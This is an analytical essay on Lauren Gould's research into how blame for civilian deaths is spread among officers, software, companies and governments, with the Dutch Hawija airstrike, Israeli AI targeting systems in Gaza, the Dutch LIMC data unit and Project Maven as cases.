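# Lauren Gould on responsibility for civilian deaths in algorithmic warfare

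## Gould's argument and its origin in the Hawija airstrike

Lauren Gould, a conflict researcher at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, argues that responsibility for civilian deaths becomes unclear when officers, software, data and companies all contribute to the choice of targets. Officers point to the technology, companies say they do not control its use, and governments deny using it. Her argument grew out of a Dutch airstrike on the Iraqi town of Hawija in June 2015, which involved no known AI. The Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge the strike until November 2019.

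Gould is an associate professor of Conflict Studies and, according to Utrecht University, leads two relevant research programmes. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, which she founded with the conflict scholar Jolle Demmers, studies how Western states fight from a distance and how this affects civilians and democratic control at home. Realities of Algorithmic Warfare, which she set up with the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey, studies military AI. Utrecht University's *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare* lists the programme's questions, which include why militaries develop these systems, where they try them out, how autonomous they really are, and how they affect civilian harm and accountability.

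Gould usually analyses assemblages, which are changing arrangements of people, institutions, technologies and ideas that together produce an outcome. According to Utrecht University's publication list, the word was already in the title of her 2016 doctoral thesis on international criminal law in northern Uganda. A researcher who looks for assemblages will tend to find that many people helped make a death possible. Whether one person should still carry the blame is a separate legal and political question.

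Remote warfare means fighting from a distance through air and drone strikes, special forces, contractors and local partners, with little risk to one's own soldiers. Algorithmic warfare is military operations in which software that finds patterns in data helps to select, rank or approve targets. Civilian harm covers deaths, injuries and lasting damage to homes, services, livelihoods and mental health. Accountability means having to disclose and explain one's actions and bear legal, political or financial consequences for them.

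An AI decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person who formally makes the decision, while an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. They differ at the end of the kill chain, the steps from identifying a target to attacking it. Decision support keeps a human in the loop, a person who must approve the system's output before anyone acts on it, so someone is always formally responsible for the attack. Gould questions how much that approval means in practice. The two categories are easy to confuse. For example, the Utrecht University page lists Habsora, an Israeli system that recommends targets, alongside drone swarms and loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that circle until they find a target.

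### The remote warfare paradox

Before Gould wrote about AI, she and Demmers developed a theory about distance in war. *The Remote Warfare Paradox* (Demmers and Gould, 2020) starts from Immanuel Kant's argument that citizens who would have to fight, pay and repair the damage will think hard before they agree to a war. Elected leaders know this and fear casualties among their own voters, so they prefer aircraft, drones and local allies to ground troops. But if the burdens of war are what make democracies cautious, removing those burdens should remove the caution too. The public's dislike of casualties, which ought to restrain a democracy, then makes it readier to use force.

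The chapter also illustrates the theory's account of scrutiny with two cases. In 2011, US law required President Obama to end the bombing of Libya after sixty days unless Congress authorised it. White House lawyers concluded that the campaign did not count as "hostilities", because no American ground troops took part and no Americans were likely to die, and the bombing continued without a vote. In 2015, the Dutch parliament agreed to non-lethal aid for moderate Syrian militias, on condition that it received regular updates. Three years later, the newspaper *Trouw* revealed that the government had supplied more than 22 militias with trucks, laptops and uniforms worth 25 million euros, and that the Dutch public prosecutor regarded one of them as a terrorist organisation. The foreign ministry responded by declaring the programme classified.

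These cases support the claim about scrutiny well. In Libya the legal test depended on the risk to American troops, so low risk directly removed a parliamentary check. The cases are weaker evidence that democracies now go to war more often. Demmers and Gould "foresee" and "conjecture" this, but they do not compare how often democracies used force before and after they could do so remotely.

The chapter also gives evidence that some people at home do care. More than 3,000 volunteers helped Amnesty International and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths from airstrikes, to trace the destruction of the Syrian city of Raqqa in 2017. The two organisations built a database of over 1,600 civilians reportedly killed by the US-led coalition. The coalition acknowledged 159 of these deaths. Demmers and Gould see the lack of media coverage and the official denials as signs of how governments reduce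 the impact of such findings. Hawija is a useful case for studying this because the official denials about it eventually failed.

### The strike and the people behind it

In October 2014 the Netherlands sent F-16 fighter jets to the US-led campaign against Islamic State (IS) in Iraq and Syria. The Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), the official commission that later investigated the Hawija strike, describes a kill chain of six phases that all coalition members followed. A commander sets the aims. Staff select and rank possible targets. They then choose weapons and calculate a collateral damage estimate, which predicts the side effects of a given weapon on a given kind of target. The commander decides whether to attack. An officer from the country whose aircraft will fly, called the red card holder, then checks the attack against that country's rules and can stop it. Aircraft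 carry out the attack, and analysts assess the damage.

In late 2014 the CIA identified a group of warehouses in Hawija as a factory for car bombs. Jacobin's *The Many Casualties of Precision Warfare* also describes the Dutch jets that later bombed them as acting on US-supplied intelligence. Coalition planners classed the site as purely military and expected no civilian deaths from an attack at night. The target passed through a coalition working group and two targeting boards before final approval, and the Dutch red card holder, at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, consented for the Netherlands. Just after midnight on 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed the warehouses. The explosives stored inside went off and flattened the surrounding district.

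The official toll is 70 civilian deaths, a number that came from press reports. US Central Command (Centcom), the American headquarters in charge of the war against IS, used it in its statistics without independently confirming it. Gould's team later published field research that puts the minimum at 85.

According to Airwars, CIA informants had warned the coalition before the strike that civilians lived in the area. The CIA's own concern about the neighbouring homes did not go beyond the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of English-speaking countries to which the Netherlands does not belong, and Dutch commanders did not ask for it. But Dutch military chiefs had heard that the impact could exceed the official estimate, according to ministry documents obtained by the newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS (DutchNews.nl, 2020). They went ahead because they judged the expected side effects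 "not excessive given the expected military advantage". This is the test in the law of war, which forbids attacks whose foreseeable harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military gain, but permits some attacks that will kill civilians.

The estimate depended on accurate information about the area. When defence minister Ank Bijleveld confirmed the Dutch role in November 2019, she told parliament that the intelligence had been incomplete and that planners had assumed nobody lived nearby, as DutchNews.nl (2019) reported. The commission found that families lived in the industrial zone, above and beside workshops and shops, and that people who had fled other IS-held areas sheltered there too. The International Organization for Migration had been reporting on these displaced people since February 2015. Iraqi industrial zones, unlike Western business parks, do not empty at night. Two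 residential districts also lay 150 to 250 metres from the target.

None of these steps involved an AI system, yet nobody in the chain had the whole picture. The Americans knew most about the site, but the Dutch dropped the bomb, relying on intelligence they could not fully see. On the Dutch side, formal responsibility still lay with one person. Bijleveld herself told parliament in 2020 that a defence minister is ultimately responsible for a mission, even when it does not go as expected. But the knowledge needed to explain the deaths was scattered. A minister can accept formal responsibility and still be unable, or unwilling, to say what happened.

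### The government's answers

Airwars found that ministry officials circulated a press report of 74 civilian deaths among themselves on 5 June 2015, two days after the strike, but expressed no urgent concern about civilians in any of the released emails. Jeanine Hennis, then defence minister, told the foreign minister about possible civilian casualties and "probably" told prime minister Mark Rutte, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister 'probably' told Mark Rutte about Iraq bombing casualties* (2019). Yet later in June 2015 Hennis told parliament that she knew of no Dutch involvement in civilian deaths. Her successor, Bijleveld, admitted in 2019 that this was wrong.

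Years of silence followed the denial. Ministers declined to give details of Dutch strikes, citing security reasons, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch bomb killed 70 people in Iraq in 2015, Dutch media claims* (2019). NOS and NRC broke the story on 18 October 2019, and Bijleveld confirmed it on 4 November. Human Rights Watch described her confirmation as an admission that the ministry had known about the deaths all along.

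The dispute then turned to the number of civilian deaths. Gould, Demmers and Stel (2021) report in *No, Modern Warfare is not "Accurate" or "Accountable"* that the ministry at first said only Centcom had the authority and capacity to establish whether civilians had died. But a coalition spokesman had already told Dutch reporters in a December 2018 email that the explosions had killed 70 civilians, a figure the coalition later withdrew. Centcom stated on 20 November 2019 that civilian deaths were likely but that its investigation could not confirm how many.

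In December 2019 the ministry told parliament that a casualty graph in a Pentagon study did not include Hawija. Woods (2019), then director of Airwars, checked this against the coalition's own data. For the months when the graph spiked, the coalition had by then confirmed only three incidents in Iraq. It recorded 70 deaths at Hawija and one injury in each of the other two, so only Hawija could account for the spike.

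In a letter of 13 January 2020 to the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, Bijleveld set out the Dutch understanding of the case and asked him to confirm that Hawija was therefore not part of the American totals. The Dutch Ministry of Defence (2020) released the letter with two Centcom statements. The reply of 24 March showed that the 70 deaths were in the totals after all. Centcom considered them "more credible than not", but had been wrong to list them among confirmed deaths.

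Once Centcom's count was known, the minister stopped deferring to Centcom. She now argued that even the Americans could never know how many of the dead were civilians, because of "the difficulty of distinguishing retrospectively between IS fighters and civilians".

### Strategic ignorance

Gould and Nora Stel, a conflict scholar at Radboud University in Nijmegen, studied the accounts that Dutch officials gave of Hawija. In *Strategic ignorance and the legitimation of remote warfare* (2021), they observe that the main feature of these accounts is a variety of claims not to know. They trace a sequence from denial to secrecy to what they call strategic ignorance, in which not knowing something, or claiming that it cannot be known, protects authorities from blame.

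Gould and Stel argue that governments justify remote war by describing it as riskless, precise and caring towards civilians. They call this a "regime of truth", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a set of statements that a society treats as true and its institutions maintain. A strike that kills 70 civilians threatens this description. If officials can keep the deaths from becoming an established fact, the description survives and can be used to justify the next war.

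A claim of ignorance is harder to challenge than a lie or a secret. A document or a witness can refute a lie. Officials who keep something secret admit that there is something to know, and their files can be leaked or declassified. Someone who says "I do not know" has asserted nothing about the event, so a critic has to prove what that person knew or could have found out. Rutte gave a clear example in parliament on 27 November 2019, when he said of June 2015, "I do not have a memory of being told". Utrecht University's *Strategic ignorance and the legitimation of remote warfare* opens its summary with these words. Hennis recalled that she had probably told him, but this could not settle the matter. Rutte denied any cover-up in the same debate, as DutchNews.nl reported in *There was no cover up over Iraq casualties, prime minister tells MPs* (2019).

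The obvious objection is that the minister was right. Identifying the dead after an airstrike is hard, and it was unusually hard in Hawija. The blast destroyed the area, and IS held the town until October 2017, so coalition investigators could not safely visit before then. Even the field researchers could not trace everyone, because few survivors knew the displaced people who had come from elsewhere. *Hawija airstrike reverberating effects on civilians under international humanitarian law* therefore treats the figure of 85 as too low. An honest official could not have given an exact number in 2020.

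That reply is reasonable, but it applies only to the number of deaths. It was always less uncertain that civilians had died. Centcom thought it likely, and by May 2020 Bijleveld was telling parliament that everyone knew civilians had died. The difficulty also does not explain the denial of June 2015, when an honest answer would have been that there were reports of many deaths and the ministry could not yet verify them. After IS lost the town, people could go there and ask residents. Gould's team and its partners did so and arrived at a minimum number of deaths, which no Dutch official had tried to establish.

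Gould and her co-authors also argue that officials undercut their own claim that strikes from afar are precise when they say that nobody can tell from afar who died. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, since watching a building before an attack is a different task from identifying bodies under rubble. But at Hawija the planners had also failed at the first task. In the same article, Gould and her co-authors compare the American response to a 2019 strike on the Syrian town of Baghuz. The Pentagon acknowledged 80 deaths but maintained that it could not determine how many were civilians, because women and children in IS sometimes took up arms.

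The theory is weakest on intention. Gould and Stel write of "feigned and imposed ignorance" and of "deliberate unknowing". Public statements can show that not knowing was useful to a minister, but not, by themselves, that the minister knew or chose not to find out. Bijleveld's letter to Esper can be read both ways. She did ask, at the highest level available to her, and she passed on an answer that, as she told MPs, did not suit her at all. But she asked Esper to confirm a conclusion that favoured the ministry. She also asked to share the American investigation reports in full, while acknowledging that this would be difficult. Esper refused. Four weeks later, parliament received partly blacked-out versions, which journalists had obtained under the US Freedom of Information Act. MPs in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, asked her in writing whether she had ever requested a redacted version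 too.

Gould and Stel published an opinion piece in NRC on 13 May 2020 under a title that translates as "Ignorance in a war is no excuse". The next day, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Transparantie over luchtaanvallen in de strijd tegen IS*, the Socialist MP Sadet Karabulut voiced the same suspicion, asking Bijleveld whether she simply did not want to know the truth. Bijleveld answered that she could only work with the information she had, and that secrecy rules limited what she could release. Salima Belhaj, of the governing party D66, pointed out that this was the fourth time the house had debated the subject with Bijleveld.

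Dutch MPs held four debates in about half a year, which sits uneasily with one part of Gould's theory. They had lacked information and pressed hard once journalists supplied it, so remote war had not made them indifferent. Gould and Stel's claim that deliberate unknowing obstructs accountability "fundamentally and indefinitely" also looks too strong, although the four-year delay did harm the survivors. In May 2020 the house unanimously adopted a motion by Belhaj that called transparency about civilian casualties inadequate, and an official commission of inquiry followed. When the commission asked for the ministry's files, the ministry took until the summer of 2021 to give its first answer. The documents were spread across several digital systems, and staff had to search for them by hand.

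## Gaza: how officers, software and the state share a targeting decision

Gould's argument about AI draws mainly on Israel's military campaign in Gaza, which followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli military says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, and AI decision-support systems reportedly helped to find them. By comparison, the coalition had about half a year to study one group of warehouses in Hawija.

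Most public knowledge of these systems comes from anonymous insiders. Seven current and former members of the Israeli intelligence community spoke to +972 Magazine for *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which the magazine published with its sister site Local Call in November 2023. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting spoke to the magazine for *‘Lavender’* (2024).

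They described three systems. Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to attack. Where's Daddy? tracks people the military has already marked and alerts an officer when they enter their family home. Human Rights Watch points out none of these is an autonomous weapon. It confirmed that the military uses a tool that works like Where's Daddy?, but it could not document when and where the military used any of the systems.

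### From a phone to an airstrike

B., a senior officer who used Lavender, said that most of its mistakes came from phones that had changed hands. A Hamas fighter might, for example, pass his old phone to a brother who has nothing to do with the group.

The mistake begins in the data. The military collects surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its data scientists trained Lavender on the records of known militants, and the software searched everyone else's data for the features those militants shared. Human Rights Watch concludes from a 2023 presentation by an Israeli officer that the software probably uses positive unlabelled learning, in which the training data contain known examples of what to look for but no confirmed examples of what to leave out. The brother scores high because the phone still carries a fighter's contacts. One source also complained that the training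 data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, which made Lavender more likely to pick out civilians with similar communications. The people who chose those examples could be held responsible for that, and so could whoever defined "Hamas operative" so loosely.

A high score makes someone a target only once a cut-off has been set. B. told +972 Magazine that when there were too few targets, officers attacked at a lower score because their superiors were shouting for more. The brother might be safe one day and a target the next, even though nothing about him had changed. An inquiry would have to ask who lowered the cut-off and who demanded the extra targets.

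The next step is the human check. The officers say that about two weeks into the war, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score. For suspected junior militants, they only had to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The brother would pass this check because he is a man. If asked why they approved him, the officer would point to the protocol, which someone more senior had authorised. The military disputes this part of the account most directly, saying that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate.

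An officer then adds the brother to the tracking software. Officers needed little authority to do this. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, and said that in retrospect it seemed like a serious decision. The software tracks a phone, and Human Rights Watch considers phone location too unreliable to show where a particular person is.

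When the phone arrives home, officers choose a bomb and estimate how many civilians it will kill. The sources said that the army used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones, and allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each of these targets. Commanders set those limits, and one officer said that the army's international law department approved them. The estimates could also be wrong, as +972 Magazine reports that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household. Human Rights Watch found population figures that matched a ten-year-old census, and what looked like data for projecting civilian harm, in code that the military had published online, apparently by accident. At Hawija, planners had also relied on wrong information about who lived near the target.

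The pilot who drops the bomb knows the least about the intended target. Several people could be held partly responsible for the brother's death, but no one involved after the data scientists had a reason to ask whose phone it was.

### How approval becomes a rubber stamp

Gould set out her explanation in The Conversation in 2024 with fellow researchers Linde Arentze and Marijn Hoijtink. Software produces more targets, so officers have less time for each. A figure for the system's accuracy gives them a reason to trust it without looking further. Because people tend to see computer output as objective, the approval becomes a formality. B. described his own work similarly, saying he had "zero added value as a human".

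Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Gould and her co-authors argue that any reasonably high accuracy figure would have had the same effect. An accuracy rate describes the whole list, so an officer deciding about one man cannot learn from it whether his phone used to belong to someone else. An officer who relies on the rate no longer asks whether the man is a fighter, only whether the list is good enough, which the army had already decided.

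This is why Gould does not think that a human in the loop solves the problem. A rule that a person must approve every target is satisfied each time B. listens to a voice and says yes, even if B. lacks the time, evidence or freedom to refuse. Under such a rule, a junior officer could also take the blame for a protocol that others wrote. Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones*, which summarises a longer Dutch essay by the same three researchers, notes that responsibility can pass to the technology or to its end users.

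The argument holds for cursory human checks, but it does not show that all human checks are useless. Before the war, officers had to cross-check the evidence that someone was a senior militant before they could approve an attack on him at home. The sources say the army dropped this step for junior targets because it took too long. Restoring it would slow the killing and might well catch the mistake about the brother.

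Gould repeated the argument in a May 2026 interview with the investigative site Follow the Money. Marinescu reports in *FTM Analysis* that Gould stressed nobody has verified the 90% figure, but said that it still changes how operators see their own responsibility, and that they blame the machine even when they can see errors in the data. Gould also described the American air campaign against Iran as the latest stage of a development that ran through Afghanistan, Ukraine and Gaza, in which a faster kill chain has become a goal in itself.

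Gould has also published an article with Arentze and Hoijtink, "Tracing Algorithmic Harm", which the University of Antwerp lists in *Critical Studies on Security* for 2026. It follows military AI from its design in technology companies to its use and its effects on civilians, according to *The Algorithmic Kill Chain*, an episode of the podcast *Intelligence Explosion* in which Gould discusses the article.

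### What the numbers can support

Four of the officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people. A 10% error rate would mean that 3,700 of them were marked by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Even that count of wrong names is uncertain. If the sample had contained 300 people, chance alone could put the true rate between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The changing cut-off is a bigger problem. B. said that 37,000 was a peak, and that the number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. Lowering the cut-off adds people who look less like known militants, so a check made at one cut-off is weak evidence of the error rate at a lower one. The army also judged the sample by its own idea of who counted as Hamas.

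The 20-second figure comes from B. alone. He described how long he chose to spend confirming that a target was male, and said that the attack still required an estimate of civilian deaths. At that pace, 37,000 checks would take about 206 hours, or less than three working days for ten officers. Utrecht University's *Does AI really reduce casualties in war?*, a 2025 interview with Gould, says that Israeli officers "had just 20 seconds", as if this were a limit on all of them. This affects blame, because a limit set by the army would give an officer an excuse that he lacks if he decides for himself that 20 seconds is enough.

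Gould's work also repeats the claim that AI raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. The higher figure describes the fighting of May 2021, but the Utrecht University interview places it in the Gaza war. +972 Magazine took both numbers from an interview that Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, gave to the news site Ynet. An English version, Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, dates from mid-2023, months before the Gaza war. Kochavi said that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, so he was comparing a quiet period with an 11-day war. In late 2022 he had made a much smaller claim. According to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*, he said that the military now produced a year's worth of targets in a month or two. That is a 6- to 12-fold increase, compared with a 730-fold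 increase from 50 a year to 100 a day.

Nobody outside the military knows which features Lavender uses. Gould and her co-authors write that it treats frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious, so that people who flee their homes make themselves targets. This effect would be cruel, and it is plausible, but the examples come from a 2021 book that does not mention Lavender, in which the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, explained how to build a "target machine".

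### Who blames whom

In the 2025 interview, Gould said that officers, companies and governments all deflect blame, and that governments often deny using the systems at all.

Israel admits to using the software but denies that it chooses people. In November 2023 the military announced that it was using the Gospel to produce targets quickly. After the report on Lavender, it told the Guardian that it "does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives", only tools that help analysts to organise intelligence, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing sources. This denial is hard to reconcile with the military's earlier statements. In a lecture in 2023, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre said that an AI system had helped to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021, though he also said that people make the final decisions.

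Gould and Stel found strategic ignorance in the Netherlands, where ministers said they could not know who had died. The Israeli military, by contrast, says it does know, because its analysts examine every target. That claim could be tested against the target files, but the military has not released them.

The evidence about officers is mixed. B. comes closest to what Gould describes. He trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. Others blamed people, and spoke of a wish for revenge after 7 October, commanders who demanded targets, and limits on civilian deaths that were far too loose. But the officers had chosen to talk to critical journalists, and may be unusually willing to blame their superiors or themselves. Their interviews show how the software made killing feel less personal,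 but are weaker evidence that officers generally use it as an excuse.

According to one of +972 Magazine's sources, a military data science team trained Lavender, so the army seems to have chosen the training data and cut-off itself. Technology companies, including Microsoft, matter more as suppliers of computing power and storage.

### Did the rules or the software cause the deaths?

If commanders decided to bomb junior militants at home with their families, perhaps the software is a distraction. Talk of algorithms might help those commanders by making their decision look like a technical failure. Downey (2025) argues in *The alibi of AI* that AI targeting exonerates the political pursuit of endless war. Schwarz (2026) writes in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* that responsibility in warfare "remains a human affair".

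A simple calculation supports the objection. One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses and kills everyone inside, but Lavender was wrong about ten of the men. Then 1,010 civilians die. The software's errors account for 110 of them, the ten men and the people living with them. The other 900 would die even if the software made no errors, because the army bombed correctly identified men at home with their families.

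The order of events also supports this. On 9 October 2023 the military's spokesman said "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Half of the targets in the first five days (1,329 of 2,687) were "power targets", high-rises and public buildings that, according to intelligence sources, the military attacks mainly to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. The Gospel may have suggested some of them, but the military had publicly used the category since 2014. B. said the army attacked almost without considering civilian deaths in the first week. The blanket approval of Lavender's lists came about a week later.

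The officers also disagree about what followed. One, E., told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Another said that when ground troops entered Gaza, a few weeks into the war, the army began to track everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, the blanket approval came when this bombing was nearly over, and Lavender accounts for far fewer deaths than the report suggests.

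The best reply is that the software made the permissive rules workable on a large scale. In earlier wars the army approved attacks on people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. That list had a few dozen names, so officers could investigate each one. If a proper investigation takes one eight-hour day, investigating 37,000 people would take one officer about 150 years. An order to kill every member of Hamas's military wing would have stalled without some way to find them.

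This reply can be checked against the number of attacks in past wars. +972 Magazine gives the totals below, and the daily rates are calculated from them.

| Year of operation | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

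The military already had its new target-producing software in 2021 but attacked no faster than in 2008 or 2012, so the software alone did not raise the pace. But intelligence sources said that the air force had no targets of military value left after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it was attacking three times as fast and had still not run out of targets after nearly two months. C., another officer, said that if one attack fell through, he moved on to one of the 36,000 others waiting.

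Commanders decided how many civilians they would kill for each target, and the software removed the shortage of targets that had limited earlier wars. Gould therefore has good grounds to study the software as a cause of civilian harm. The commanders are no less responsible, since they approved both the software and the limits on civilian deaths.

By the same reasoning, AI could reduce harm. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that software could reduce unintended casualties by processing far more intelligence than a human analyst can, provided that it is reliable and rarely raises false alarms. An army could set Lavender's cut-off very high and treat a high score only as a reason to start investigating. It could also use tracking software to wait until a man is away from his family. Gould calls the claim that AI reduces civilian deaths highly questionable, and argues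 that a faster kill chain inevitably causes more. "Inevitably" goes too far, because an army can use the time software saves to check targets more carefully.

Israel's own figures suggest that much depends on this choice. In his 2022 speech, Kochavi said precise intelligence and weapons had kept civilian deaths in recent Gaza conflicts to two for every combatant killed. A year later, in the new war, the military estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants, while Gaza's authorities counted 14,800 dead. That would mean between 4 and 14 other people were killed for each militant. Both ratios are rough, and the later one may miss militants buried in tunnels. The military had had AI targeting software since at least 2021, but its rules were much looser in 2023.

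## Developers and suppliers: a Dutch army data unit and Microsoft in Israel

Some of Lavender's mistakes in Gaza became likely when people chose its training data, before any officer saw a name. Gould also studies this earlier stage. *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare* (Gould, Hoijtink and colleagues, 2023) draws on older research which found that nuclear weapons came out of conflicts and deals among the people involved in designing them, and were not an inevitable result of technical progress. If the same is true of targeting software, the people who made it could have built it differently or not at all, and can be asked to explain their choices.

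Gould and her co-authors also argue that peacetime data work and killing are hard to separate. An army may collect data to track disinformation and later use the same data and methods to find targets.

But a programmer may not know how an army will use the code years later, and may be unable to stop it. How responsible developers and suppliers are depends on what they could have known and prevented.

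### Eight months without a mandate

On 19 March 2020, a week after the first Dutch lockdown began, the commander of the armed forces ordered the immediate creation of the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC). "Information manoeuvre" is the Dutch military's term for gathering and analysing information quickly enough to act and fight on it. LIMC's official task was to analyse online information about the pandemic for military and civilian decision-makers. The commander also wanted the army to gain experience with techniques that would improve military operations.

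Most of LIMC's first staff came from an army intelligence unit that had started in December 2019 to train soldiers in collecting data from the live internet. LIMC worked in the same barracks as that unit and had the same aims. Ministry lawyers had already warned about the unit. The Dutch army may collect such data widely on missions abroad. At home, it may process personal data only if another state body formally asks for help and the army obtains an exemption from the privacy rules. The unit had neither a request nor an exemption.

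The Dutch army data unit began by forecasting which hospitals would run short of respirators and masks. Its commander also wanted to predict citizens' moods and behaviour. Civilian and army lawyers separately concluded that the legal basis was "razor thin at best". Officers of increasingly high rank asked the civilian lawyers to be more constructive, and the commander of the armed forces wrote that "we must push these boundaries".

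LIMC staff then used personal contacts at the office of the national counterterrorism coordinator, which agreed to submit a request for help. The staff started work before the ministry had approved the request, on the understanding that they would avoid personal data. Avoiding it proved almost impossible because social media posts come from people. One employee complained that the privacy law was so rigid that they could no longer even read the newspaper.

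The analysts' solution was Meltwater, a Norwegian company's marketing tool for measuring what customers think of products. An analyst could enter terms such as "lockdown" and "prime minister" and receive a diagram of associated words and a score for how positive or negative the mood was. The analysts believed this let them monitor public opinion legally, because they did not process the posts themselves.

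LIMC followed anti-vaccination groups, Black Lives Matter and other protest movements, and sent weekly reports to the police, the justice ministry and the counterterrorism coordinator. When it sent an alert about a demonstration planned for 21 June 2020 in The Hague, someone at the police replied that they were "very impressed". By the end of that month, 41 people worked at LIMC.

Around the same time, the ministry's policy department refused to sign the coordinator's request. It objected that the army regularly offered its services informally and started the legal process only afterwards. In July the department learned from an interior ministry call that LIMC's reports were already circulating. Senior officials told LIMC on 25 August to stop distributing them. The army kept planning a permanent unit, and its commander approved the resources on 20 October.

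On 16 November 2020 NRC, one of the two outlets that had broken the Hawija story, revealed what LIMC was doing. Bijleveld, who was still defence minister, halted its activities. The ministry's legal department concluded in February 2021 that LIMC had broken the law. An independent commission agreed in December 2022 but proposed making the law more flexible to deal with threats that fall between war and peace.

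### How the unit held off its critics

The government released more than 400 emails, minutes and orders after a freedom of information request by NRC, according to the website of Gould's Intimacies of Remote Warfare programme (IRW). Gould, Hoijtink, Martine Jaarsma and Jack Davies coded 1,600 pages of this material. They treated LIMC as an assemblage and applied the anthropologist Tania Li's list of six practices that hold such arrangements together, which she had developed in a study of community forest management. The practices include agreeing on a shared problem, containing criticism and turning political questions into technical ones.

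The study identifies three habits that deflected criticism:

- **Entrepreneurialism** is the belief that an army must innovate like a start-up. It makes legal review look like red tape.
- **Informality** means making deals through personal contacts and leaving the paperwork for later. LIMC staff met their partners in person while most of the country was in lockdown and the objectors were in The Hague.
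- **Experimentation** turns failures into lessons. After the NRC article, official documents consistently called the unit "the experimental LIMC", and Bijleveld told parliament that the importance of experimenting helped to explain why the army had set it up.

The evidence for informality is the strongest, since the policy department complained about it at the time. These habits only partly deflected criticism, as Gould and her co-authors acknowledge. The habits kept the unit going for eight months, but officials still refused the request and ordered the reports to stop, and newspaper coverage then ended the unit. The authors reply that the underlying idea survived, because the commission wanted to loosen the law rather than restrain the army.

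They also suggest that such practices will "further diffuse lines of responsibility". Their own documents partly contradict this. The record has gaps because some conversations took place in person, but the files show which commander ordered the work, who warned against it and who carried on regardless. Responsibility in this case was more hidden than diffuse, and publishing the files did much to reveal it.

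### From a data unit to lethal systems

LIMC selected no targets. Its case shows that officers can start using a technology before they have permission, with support from the top of the armed forces, and treat their own lawyers as an obstacle, but not how common this is. Researchers could study LIMC in such detail because it had caused a scandal, and a unit that listened to its lawyers would probably have left no comparable public record.

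The legal problem does not apply directly to targeting either. LIMC evaded domestic privacy rules that hardly restrict the army on missions abroad. The law of war is the main limit on targeting, and different people check compliance with it, such as the red card holder in the Hawija strike. The study also does not show that any of LIMC's software or data later helped to choose a target.

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, is a closer comparison. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the project. Manson said that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, told people not to break the law but cared less if they broke policy. The team tried its first algorithms in Somalia, partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. Detections flickered on and off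 the screen, and analysts soon stopped using them. The team sent someone to help, and eventually an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen.

By April 2026 American forces were using Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, in the war against Iran. They said they had hit more than 12,000 targets, though Manson noted that AI was not necessarily the reason for that number. Maven therefore supports Gould's view that the habits found at LIMC also shape lethal systems. It also suggests that an organisation with an experimental culture can still observe a legal limit that LIMC did not.

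### Start-ups, cloud firms and war as a testing ground

Companies played a minor part in the LIMC case, but they are central to Gould's work with Arentze and Hoijtink on drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their movements. Their 2024 chapter, "Assembling the Future of Warfare", places this technology in a Dutch "military-industrial-commercial complex", a term that includes commercial technology firms as well as the traditional arms industry. According to IRW, the three researchers examine the partnership between the Dutch defence ministry, the start-up Avalor AI and other private companies.

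Much of this cooperation happens in field labs, where soldiers, start-ups and technical universities try out ideas and treat failure as useful. In the LIMC study, Gould and her co-authors cite the swarm chapter on these labs. The budget of the army unit that runs about ten of them rose from 250,000 euros in 2017 to 20 million in 2019.

Avalor AI can test its products directly in the war in Ukraine through new business partners there, IRW reports, and products sold as "Ukraine-tested" attract more interest from buyers. Avalor AI's Korthals Altes hopes that the Ukrainian partners will also supply the Dutch ministry after the war. The benefit to Ukraine seems smaller, because drones only partly replace the artillery it lacks. Arentze, Gould and Hoijtink wrote about the subject again in a 2025 article listed by Utrecht University, "Oorlog als proeftuin voor militaire AI" ("War as a testing ground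 for military AI").

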